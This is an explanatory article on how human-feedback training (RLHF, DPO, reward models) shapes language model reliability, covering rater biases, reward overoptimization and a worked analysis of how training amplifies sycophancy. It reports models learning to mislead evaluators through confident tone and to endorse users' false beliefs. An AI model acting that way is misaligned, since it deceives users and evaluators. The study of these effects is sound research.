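# How human feedback in training affects the reliability of language model output

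## How models are trained on human ratings, and what reliability means

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developer first trains it only to make these predictions, using a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues a question with whatever resembles its training text, which may be an answer, another question or a popular misconception. To turn it into an assistant, developers tune it on human judgement. People write example answers, then compare or rate the model's answers, and training moves the model towards what they preferred. The best-known form of this tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

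People tend to prefer the tuned model's answers, but those answers aren't necessarily more reliable, because a rater can approve of an answer that is wrong. How closely approval matches the truth depends on details of the training procedure, so this section describes the procedure first.

### The training stages

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI describe the training method that much later work follows. They turned GPT-3, a base model, into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts, and the base model learned to imitate them.

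In the second stage, the contractors ranked answers instead of writing them, with four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Most of the answers came from the fine-tuned model. Each ranking yields a set of preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one the rater preferred. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so the training labels themselves contained a good deal of disagreement.

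Those pairs train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between that number and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking things by paired comparison. In words, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores. In symbols, with $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores:

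$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.0. The gap is 0.5, $e^{-0.5}$ is about 0.61, and 1/1.61 is about 0.62, so raters should choose A about 62% of the time. Scores of 7.5 and 7.0 give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. The formula doesn't account for whether A or B is true, so a predicted 62% could mean that every rater finds A very slightly better but sometimes chooses B, or that 38% of raters noticed an error in A and the rest did not.

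Training adjusts the reward model to assign the highest probability it can to the choices raters made. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted the choices of the contractors whose ratings they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of contractors whose ratings were not used in training 70% of the time. The contractors agreed with each other at a similar rate.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person rates anything in this loop. The quantity that training maximizes is the average of

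$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from. The second term is a penalty for drift. Its average is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

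A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization pressure, so training pushes harder towards high reward. In the exact solution, each answer's original probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results are rescaled to sum to one. If the starting model produced the two answers above equally often, then with $\beta = 1$ the tuned model produces A and B in a ratio of 62 to 38, the same proportion in which raters preferred them. With $\beta = 0.1$ it produces A more than 99% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, but lowering $\beta$ still shifts the model towards higher-reward answers.

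Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to find a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO). Turned around, the solution expresses an answer's reward through the two models' probabilities for it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula the extra term cancels:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}\right)$$

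Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as before, $1/(1+e^{-t})$. The developer can now train the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or new answers to score. The raters' labels are still the only source of information about which answers are good, so any mistakes in them affect the model more directly.

### What "reliable" can mean

An invented example shows how the measures differ. A user asks when a town's iron bridge opened and who designed it. The town archive, the trusted standard here, gives 1887. The model replies: "The bridge opened in 1878, as the council minutes record. I am 90% sure of the date. I don't know who designed it."

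Correctness is whether an answer is true or does the task by a trusted standard, and the date is incorrect. If the minutes contain no such entry, the citation is also a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Plausibility is how likely a reader is to accept the answer. The reply is plausible because it gives a precise year, names a source and ends with a frank admission, and a reader without access to the archive has little reason to doubt it.

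Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, and it has to be measured over many replies. If a model states 90% confidence in each of a hundred dates and gets ninety right, it is well calibrated even though ten are wrong. If it gets sixty right, it is overconfident. A calibrated model can still be wrong often, provided that its stated confidence is low enough.

The last sentence of the reply is an abstention. It asserts nothing false about the designer, but it doesn't help a user if the archive has the name. A model that declined every question would never state a falsehood, so tests of truthfulness need a second measure. Ouyang and colleagues reported truthfulness both alone and combined with informativeness. In one condition, they instructed the model to reply "I have no comment" when unsure.

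Definitions also differ between studies. Ouyang and colleagues counted as hallucination only information that a model added to a text it had been given, for instance when summarizing it. They would not have counted the invented date of the bridge.

Plausible answers do the most harm when they are wrong. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that human evaluators accept as correct. If evaluators accept 60 of 100 wrong replies like the one about the bridge, the rate is 60%. In *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers, Türkoğlu (2026) advises checking factual accuracy separately from whether an answer sounds helpful.

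### True, human and trained reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The true reward is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer. Determining it typically takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training. The human reward is the rating that individual people give in practice, usually under time pressure. The trained reward is the automatic score that replaces their ratings during optimization, most often a reward model's output.

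In their programming experiment, a program counted as truly correct if it passed every unit test for the problem, 34 on average. Human evaluators in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program, so Wen and colleagues trained the model on whether a program passed the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as two evaluators correlated with each other (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49). The reward imitated the evaluators' judgments well and therefore missed much of what they missed, because a program could pass the two simplest tests and fail the others.

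Optimization raises the trained reward by any available means. One is to raise the true reward, since correct programs pass simple tests. The model may also exploit a fault found only in the trained reward, in which case a person who looks at the output can see that it is bad and reject it. But if the reward model has learned a weakness of the raters, such as a preference for confident rhetoric, output that exploits this weakness also persuades the people who check it. The trained reward and the human reward then rise together while correctness does not improve.

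Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a trained reward departs from the judge it imitates. Human labels in the necessary numbers were too expensive, so they let a large reward model play the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from the labels. The researchers then optimized against the proxies, in some runs by reinforcement learning and in others by best-of-n sampling, where a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With rising pressure, the gold score first rose and later fell. For best-of-n the curve fitted

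$$R = d(a - bd)$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants of the set-up. The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$. At twice that distance the formula puts the model back where it began.

If the proxy's errors were ordinary random noise, independent of quality, choosing the highest scores would partly select errors that happened to raise the score. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would keep rising. Because it falls instead, Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a less well-behaved distribution or that something other than noise causes the fall.

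More comparisons help, with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that $M$ comparisons carry information about at most $2M$ answers, so that tuning can do no better than pick the best of those. If quality follows a bell curve, the expected best of many grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. The achievable gain then scales roughly as

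$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

with $K$ the allowed KL drift. In their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the square-root form fitted well, though with the smallest proxy model a plain logarithm did almost equally well. Taken at face value, the form implies that five hundred times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by about 40%.

In both of these studies, a model supplied the preferences. The studies show how a trained reward differs from a stand-in for human approval, but not how far human approval differs from the truth. Collecting more labels from the same raters does not bring their approval closer to the truth, because the labels only show more precisely what the raters approve of, including their errors.

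### What developers now mix together

Few recent systems learn from human ratings alone. For some tasks, a developer can use a verifiable reward, which is an automatic check such as a unit test or a known answer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) write that a correctness check favours bad answers when someone has specified it wrongly, while a bias in a learned reward comes from the people whose preferences it learned. As the two-test example shows, a check can also be correct but test too little.

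The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes using fixed rules to grade mathematics and code where possible, and a reward model for the rest, including creative writing. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists three sources of reward for the general stage of training: rules, an earlier Qwen model that grades answers against a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences. According to the report, the third is used for open-ended requests and improves engagement and helpfulness.

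OpenAI gave a similar account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). The company wrote that its reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. The signals and their relative weights shape the trained model's behaviour.

Written rules also enter training through rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model uses to judge outputs. This is a form of AI feedback, in which a model's judgment replaces a person's. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no single right answer, but that the training then depends heavily on the judge. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek reports that it stopped using conventional reward models. For tasks that are hard to check, the model being trained also acts as the judge,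 guided by rubrics and a small set of human annotations. On-policy distillation has replaced the reinforcement learning on mixed tasks used for earlier versions. It trains the final model to match specialist models on text that the final model writes.

The effect of human feedback on a commercial model is hard to isolate because human preferences can enter through the example answers, the preference pairs, the wording of a rubric, the annotations behind an AI judge, and users' clicks on a thumbs-up button. They can also enter indirectly. OpenAI takes some of its example answers from existing models, which may carry over habits from earlier rounds of rating. Comparing a base model with the released product therefore measures the combined effect of all the training stages. Outsiders often cannot reconstruct the training process either. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language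 Models* (2026) finds that the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 include rubric-like criteria but often document them only partly.

A developer that knows how a model was trained may still not know which part of the training caused a behavior. When OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it was too agreeable, the company said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. Measuring the effect of one training stage requires an experiment that starts from the same model and varies only that stage. Wen and colleagues did this for RLHF by comparing models of about seven billion parameters before and after it. Developers rarely publish such comparisons for the most widely used systems, so the clearest evidence on the effects of human ratings comes from much smaller models trained with a simpler recipe.

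## What raters reward and which errors they miss

Whoever designs a task for labelling preference pairs chooses the raters, how much time they have, whether they may look things up, and whether they give one overall verdict or several separate ones. These choices affect how often raters notice factual errors and how heavily they penalize them.

### Choices in designing a rating task

Crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks through a website, are cheap and numerous, so a developer can have several of them rate each answer and combine their ratings. This cancels out individual slips but not a mistake that most of them make. Specialists can recognise errors in law or medicine that other people would have to look up, but they are scarcer and cost more. The users who wrote the prompts know best what they wanted, and they vote for free. But many of them asked because they didn't know the answer,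 and nobody checks whether they read the answers. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing language models, warns that some users may not read both answers before voting and may judge by length, tone or formatting.

Raters can notice an answer's tone in seconds, but checking its facts can take many minutes. When ratings are quick, the same budget covers more comparisons. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, paid crowdworkers £0.30 to give two answers an overall score and £0.60 to check both against a list of errors. Median pay came to over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than about 85 seconds to score and less than three minutes to check. They told the error checkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but three minutes is little time to do that for two answers and also look for at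 least six other kinds of error.

When raters don't look anything up, their ratings can measure how plausible an answer seems to an unaided reader. The ratings can't establish that the answer is correct unless the raters already know the facts. A developer can also give raters an AI critic that points out possible errors.

A single overall score is quick to give and provides the label a reward model needs. It also lets raters weigh qualities that nobody thought to list as criteria. But it hides the raters' reasons, so a developer can't tell whether an answer lost because it was wrong or because it was dull. Separate scores show those reasons and let the developer decide how much accuracy should count, but in this case they cost about twice as much.

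Asking raters for separate scores also changes their overall scores. For almost every error type in the experiment, the overall scores from raters who checked a list of errors followed the errors more closely than the scores from raters who had never seen the list. Hosking and colleagues call this a priming effect. It helps developers who want raters to care about errors, but it distorts the result for those who want to know what ordinary users like.

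Another option is to require raters to justify every choice. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in role-play, did this and also gave annotators detailed criteria. They preferred the longer answer in only 51% of comparisons, close to chance. However, the answers were short, and the median difference in length was three tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the required justifications may explain little of this result.

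### What an overall score leaves out

In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested which errors an overall score reflects. They collected 900 texts: news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models of 2023 had written most of them, and the rest were human-written reference texts. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error:

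- harmful content
- faulty grammar or spelling
- claims or offers that go beyond what a chatbot can do
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- failure to follow instructions about format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual error
- misrepresentation of information in the request (inconsistency)
- self-contradiction

A different group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A regression then estimated how much the overall score drops when a given error is present. Refusal lowered the score most. Factual errors and inconsistency lowered it by much less. The four error types that had no effect in the regression were also the rarest of the ten, each occurring in under 1% of texts, so the experiment can't show how raters would treat a harmful or badly written answer.

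Raters therefore penalised inaccuracy, but only weakly. They may have noticed the errors and not minded much, or they may have missed them, since nobody had asked the scoring group to check facts. The error checkers also agreed less about factual errors (0.64) than about refusals (0.94), on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A noisier label predicts less, so part of the gap between the two weights may come from the checkers' disagreement over what was false rather than the raters' indifference to it.

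Raters who are asked to mark factual errors separately may still let other flaws affect that judgment. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rated this misplaced answer lower than the one it was paired with more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the misplaced answers, even though the prompt doesn't affect whether an answer is true and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression of the whole answer and then judge its details accordingly. As a partial remedy, they suggest precise instructions, several examples, and knowledgeable, trained raters.

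### How a confident tone hides errors

If first impressions influence the search for errors, a confident tone should make errors harder to spot. The second experiment tested this by giving the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language. It covered 1,500 new answers from the four earlier models and Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. Because tone might also change how many errors an answer contains, the three researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves for comparison. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

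| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

In answers generated without instructions about tone, the crowdworkers found factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did. In assertive answers, they found them about a tenth as often. The crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be false. Assertiveness had a similar effect on how often the crowdworkers noticed inconsistency with the request. They marked it in 2.6% of assertive answers, while the researchers marked it in 19.3%.

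The large gap between the two groups is better supported than the exact differences between tones. If the 300 checked answers were spread evenly, each tone had about 60, and the step from 20.3% to 24.6% is only two or three answers. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. In a second check that didn't depend on the hidden instructions, another group of crowdworkers rated how assertive each answer was. Error checkers had again marked fewer errors in the answers rated more assertive. The rates apply to 2023 models doing three kinds of writing task, and there is no reason to expect the same figures from current systems.

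Assertive answers also earned better overall scores. Quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. These correlations don't show whether confident wording raised the scores or whether raters perceived good answers as more confident. Either way, a reward model trained on such scores can predict them partly from tone. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the risk with an invented example in which raters prefer a fluent sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital to the correct one-word answer, "Canberra".

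Hosking and colleagues also saw a hint of this effect in a trained model. At equal quality scores, Llama 2 was the most assertive model, while Cohere's Command 52B, which had not gone through the same kind of reinforcement learning, was the least. The researchers call this preliminary evidence because the two models differ in many other ways. Raters may also reward agreement with their own views. Hosking and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2023) on how training on preferences can make models less truthful and more sycophantic.

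### Choosing an answer known to be false

Raters can't penalise errors they miss, so better fact-checking might help. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) tested whether people choose the truthful answer when they are told which one it is. In four experiments with 300 crowdworkers in the United States, each participant chose between two ChatGPT answers five times.

Two of the experiments used questions about events too recent for the model to know. One answer included an admission that the model might not know, and the other contained false information. Participants read about this difference in the instructions and then chose the answer they preferred. They chose the false answer in 247 of 355 cases, or 70%. In a second version, participants also had to say afterwards whether a sentence from their chosen answer was true, and they had to wait 30 seconds if they were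 wrong. They still chose the false answer in 273 of 400 cases, or 68%. Of those who did, 85% then judged the sentence correctly, so most of them had not simply been fooled.

The other two experiments compared a plain answer with a version that underlined its true statements in bold and crossed out its false ones in grey. Participants preferred the plain version in 223 of 370 cases (60%). In a different group, who had to answer a question about the text afterwards, the figure fell to 192 of 375 (51%). Both versions made the same claims, and participants commented that the marked one was handier for checking facts while the plain one looked neater, so the preference is better evidence about layout than about a taste for falsehood. The drop in the second group suggests that raters value help with checking more when a mistake has consequences for them.

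The preference for false answers over admissions of ignorance is harder to explain away, but it is limited as evidence about real use. Participants had not asked the questions and had no plans that depended on the answers. They also had to choose between a false answer and one that told them nothing. On a five-point scale, participants in the second version rated the importance of providing only accurate information at 4.8 on average, and the importance of providing information even if it is incorrect at 1.25. Their choices contradict these ratings, and someone who needed the answer might have chosen differently. The significance tests also treat each person's five choices as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

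Even so, the forced choice resembles the one a rater faces between a guess and an admission of ignorance. If raters prefer the guess, training on their labels discourages abstention. The researchers also had a ChatGPT model simulate participants matched to the human ones in age, gender and education. The simulated participants chose the admission of ignorance 71% of the time in the first version and 87% in the second, compared with about 30% and 32% for people. Replacing human raters with a model can therefore change which answers are preferred, and in this case it favoured the honest one.

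### Length and formatting

Length is easier to measure than tone, and raters can see it before they start reading. Length bias is favouring a longer answer more than its content deserves. A preference for longer answers doesn't prove this bias, because a longer answer may be more complete. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, scores rose with length until answers became repetitive.

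Raters tend to prefer longer answers, but many votes favour the shorter one. *BiasReducer* (2026) draws part of its test material from 140,000 votes on LMArena, a public site where visitors compare models. It keeps pairs in which people rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer than its rival and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that had learned only to favour length would get all of these pairs wrong.

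LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena and now just Arena, shows a visitor two answers from anonymous models and asks for a vote. It turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, so that each language model gets one strength score. A model could then climb the table by writing longer answers with more headings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group behind the site, introduced a correction called style control, which adds terms for style to the formula:

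$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f\right)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z_f$ is the difference between their answers in some style feature $f$, and $\gamma_f$ is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. The fit estimates the strengths and weights together. If long answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the length term accounts for that advantage and the strength scores no longer include it.

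LMSYS compares two answers on length, lists, headers and bold text. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two values by their sum and then standardises the result. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for more between short answers, giving 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens but 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520, before standardising. Length had the largest weight, 0.249, so an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had about 28% better odds of winning, or a 56% chance if the two were otherwise evenly matched. The other three weights were between 0.019 and 0.031, or 2% to 3% better odds. Correcting for these features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

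Comparison sites have since extended the method. Arena's *Sentiment Control* adds controls for the number of emoji and how positive or negative an answer sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) corrects for length, formatting and loading time, since a visitor may vote against a model for being slow. The method can handle any measurable influence on votes, even one unrelated to the text, such as loading time.

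The right correction also depends on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site stopped correcting for style in its ranking of search models in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. In May 2026 it began counting votes from chats that started with one model and that it turned into comparisons partway through. Visitors in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, so Arena added a correction for each bias.

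### Whether the correction removes bias or quality

The most recent large analysis, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), uses about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models, collected by compar:IA, the French government's site. Zilinskas works for the site. The researchers measured each answer as it stood when the user voted, and they studied features of the language itself in addition to length and formatting.

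Each additional standard deviation of bold text was associated with 20% better odds of winning when the analysis included only formatting, but only 11% when an analysis of the same votes also included length and language. Much of the apparent effect of bold text was shared with other features, because long answers tend to contain more of it. Length was associated with 8% better odds, but the figure was 45% among shorter answers and 6% among longer ones. The most stable language feature was variety of vocabulary (the share of different words in a moving window of 50 words), which was associated with 17% better odds. This may partly reflect specific technical terms, which a good answer to a specialised question would need.

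Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. It was associated with 16% better odds of winning the vote when users voted after a single exchange, and 3% better odds when they voted after several. The association for varied vocabulary hardly changed. People who read more of a model's output may rely less on its appearance when judging it. But users decide whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

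Correcting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, and gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48. If the correction removed only bias, the new ranking should agree better than the raw one with tests that have right answers. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many such tests. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the raw ranking correlated with the index at 0.72, the version corrected for formatting at 0.70, and the fully corrected version at 0.64. Correcting for formatting lowered the correlation with each of seven tests and indexes, though each difference could be due to chance.

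The correction may remove some real quality along with the bias, because better models may organise their answers more clearly and readers may be right to value that. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and corrected rankings side by side.

The same correlations are evidence that voters reward ability to some extent. Across 32 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. But these correlations compare whole models over thousands of votes, while training on preference pairs uses the individual votes. A model that knows more can win more often overall even if voters miss most errors in individual answers.

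To separate bias from quality, researchers would need to vary an answer's presentation while keeping its content fixed, and see how the votes change. Hosking and colleagues came close to this for tone by giving models hidden instructions, but the instructions also changed the content. A model told to be cautious made fewer claims and refused 24% of requests instead of 3.5%.

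## How training amplifies a small bias in the ratings

When raters favour one kind of answer slightly too often, a model trained on their ratings can end up favouring it far more than they did. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens. Their example is sycophancy, where a model endorses a user's false belief, but the mathematics also applies to length, a confident tone or any other trait that raises a reward model's score.

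### How optimization reweights answers

As described earlier, the exact solution of the RLHF objective reweights the starting model's answers by an exponential of their reward. With $\beta$ as a multiplier of the reward, it reads:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, and $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's answers. If one answer scores one point higher than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by $e^{\beta}$.

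Here $\beta$ measures optimization pressure, so a larger $\beta$ means more change. In the RLHF and DPO formulas given earlier, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, which is the reciprocal of the pressure. For example, a penalty of 0.25 is a pressure of 4.

To see what happens to a trait, let $g$ be 1 for an answer that has it and 0 for an answer that doesn't. The average of $g$ is then the share of answers with the trait, and the formula implies that this share changes by

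$$\frac{\text{Cov}\left(g,\; e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

The covariance over the starting model's answers is positive when answers with the trait have larger weights $e^{\beta r}$ on average than answers without it. The reason they score well doesn't matter, so training makes agreement more common even if agreeing answers score higher because they are warmer or longer.

For a yes-or-no trait, the change can also be written as

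$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that have the trait, $m_1$ is the average weight of those answers, and $m_0$ is the average weight of the others. The trait grows exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Under weak pressure $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$, so it is enough to check which group has the higher average reward.

### A worked example

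A user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it in 30% of its answers. Raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5 under the Bradley-Terry model. Under the simplifying assumption that all agreeing answers earn the same reward and all correcting answers earn 0.5 less, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5\beta}$.

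The starting odds of agreement are 30 to 70, or 0.43. At $\beta = 1$ the factor is 1.65, so the odds become 0.71 and the model agrees in about 41% of its answers. At $\beta = 4$ the factor is 7.4, so the odds become 3.2 and the model agrees in about 76%. A model that initially corrected the user most of the time therefore favours agreement more strongly than the raters did when $\beta = 4$.

The same calculation for a model that starts by agreeing in only 1% of its answers gives the right-hand column:

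| Pressure $\beta$ | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 41% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 76% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 98% | 60% |

The right-hand column changes little at first because the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.01 for the second model, compared with 0.21 for the first. If nearly all answers correct the user, training has few agreeing answers to promote. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a confident starting model effectively escapes amplification. That is true under moderate pressure, but the last row shows that enough pressure can amplify agreement even when it starts at 1%.

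The share $p$ refers to answers to the prompt that contains the false belief, so the model also has to stay confident after the user has stated that belief. A model that always answers the neutral question correctly may still sometimes get it wrong once the user suggests a wrong answer.

### When rare answers reverse the direction

Real rewards vary within each group, and because the weights are exponential, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a case in which every agreeing answer earns 1 and most correcting answers earn 0, but a small fraction of the correcting answers earn much more. If that fraction is 1% and those answers earn 5, the average reward is 1 for agreement and 0.05 for correction. Starting from 30%, agreement rises to 39% at $\beta = 0.5$, but it is only 32% at $\beta = 1$ and just over 1% at $\beta = 2$, where the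 rare high-scoring corrections make up most of the answers.

Strong pressure can also make a model more sycophantic on a prompt where the average reward favours correction, if a few agreeing answers score extremely well.

Very low scores have a different effect. With unlimited data, and raters who behave as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. Log-odds become very large in either direction as a choice approaches unanimity, so a few heavy losses can cancel many narrow wins. If nine in ten agreeing answers win 62% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1%, raters choose agreement in 56% of comparisons, yet its average reward is very slightly lower than that of correction. Extremely weak training would then reduce agreement. At $\beta = 1$, however, the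 absurd answers become very rare, the ordinary agreeing answers still outscore the corrections, and agreement rises from 30% to about 39%.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement to a true answer. An agreeing answer may seem more supportive even to a rater who doesn't share the belief, or the rater may hold the same misconception as the user. If the second cause matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as on public comparison sites. They offer this as a conjecture and haven't tested it.

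### Picking the best of N answers

Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, needs no further training of the language model. Shapira and colleagues show that it also reweights the starting model's answers. If $U$ is the share of answers that score no higher than a given answer, its probability is multiplied by

$$N\,U^{N-1}$$

With N = 8, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.8 times as likely, and one at the median becomes a sixteenth as likely. This formula describes the procedure exactly if no two answers tie, whereas real training only approximates the exponential formula.

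Best-of-N selection picks the answer with the highest score, however small its lead. In the worked example, every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, so best-of-N returns an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the N agrees. With N = 4, that happens 76% of the time. The result would be the same if raters had preferred agreement by only 51 to 49, as long as the reward model had learned that preference accurately.

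### How often rewards favour agreement

To measure how common such reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from an existing sycophancy test. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under a hidden instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate and correct the user. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

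On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model. Corrective answers had the higher average reward on most prompts, so training a model to maximize these rewards should make it less sycophantic on those prompts.

The researchers tested this prediction with best-of-N selection, using answers from a different model that had no instruction to agree or disagree. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. Part of this result follows from the test's design, because the same reward model divided the prompts and chose the answers. The test does show that a gap measured on artificial answers carries over to answers another model writes without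 such an instruction. A public model tuned with PPO from the same starting point was also more sycophantic than it had been before tuning, but a single pair of models is weak evidence about the cause.

The 30 to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The instruction to support the user may also have made the responses warmer or more assertive, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment, so some of the measured gap may reflect a preference for style. In at least one prompt, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which leaves no factual claim to correct. The reward models are also small, while commercial developers often use much larger ones trained on private data.

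### From the exact solution to real training

The theory assumes that the reward model learns from unlimited data and that training reaches the exact optimum. In practice, the reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and training stops after a limited number of steps.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested how well a similar covariance predicts the results of real reinforcement learning. They studied formatting and length, not sycophancy, in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They retrained its reward model in eight ways, so that it rewarded features such as headings, list markers and closing summaries more or less than before. Before each run, they measured the covariance between each feature and the change in reward across the current model's answers. They predicted that each feature would grow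 in proportion to this covariance.

The researchers made 54 training runs from six starting models. They excluded two of the eight edits, under a rule set in advance, because these made answers run on to the length limit. For the other six, the forecast gave a consistent direction for 20 feature changes, and all 20 went that way. It also explained 82% of the size of the changes in formatting and length after 200 steps. A rival forecast, based on how much deleting a feature lowered the score, explained 50%. It did worse mainly on length, which changed even though nobody had set out to reward it.

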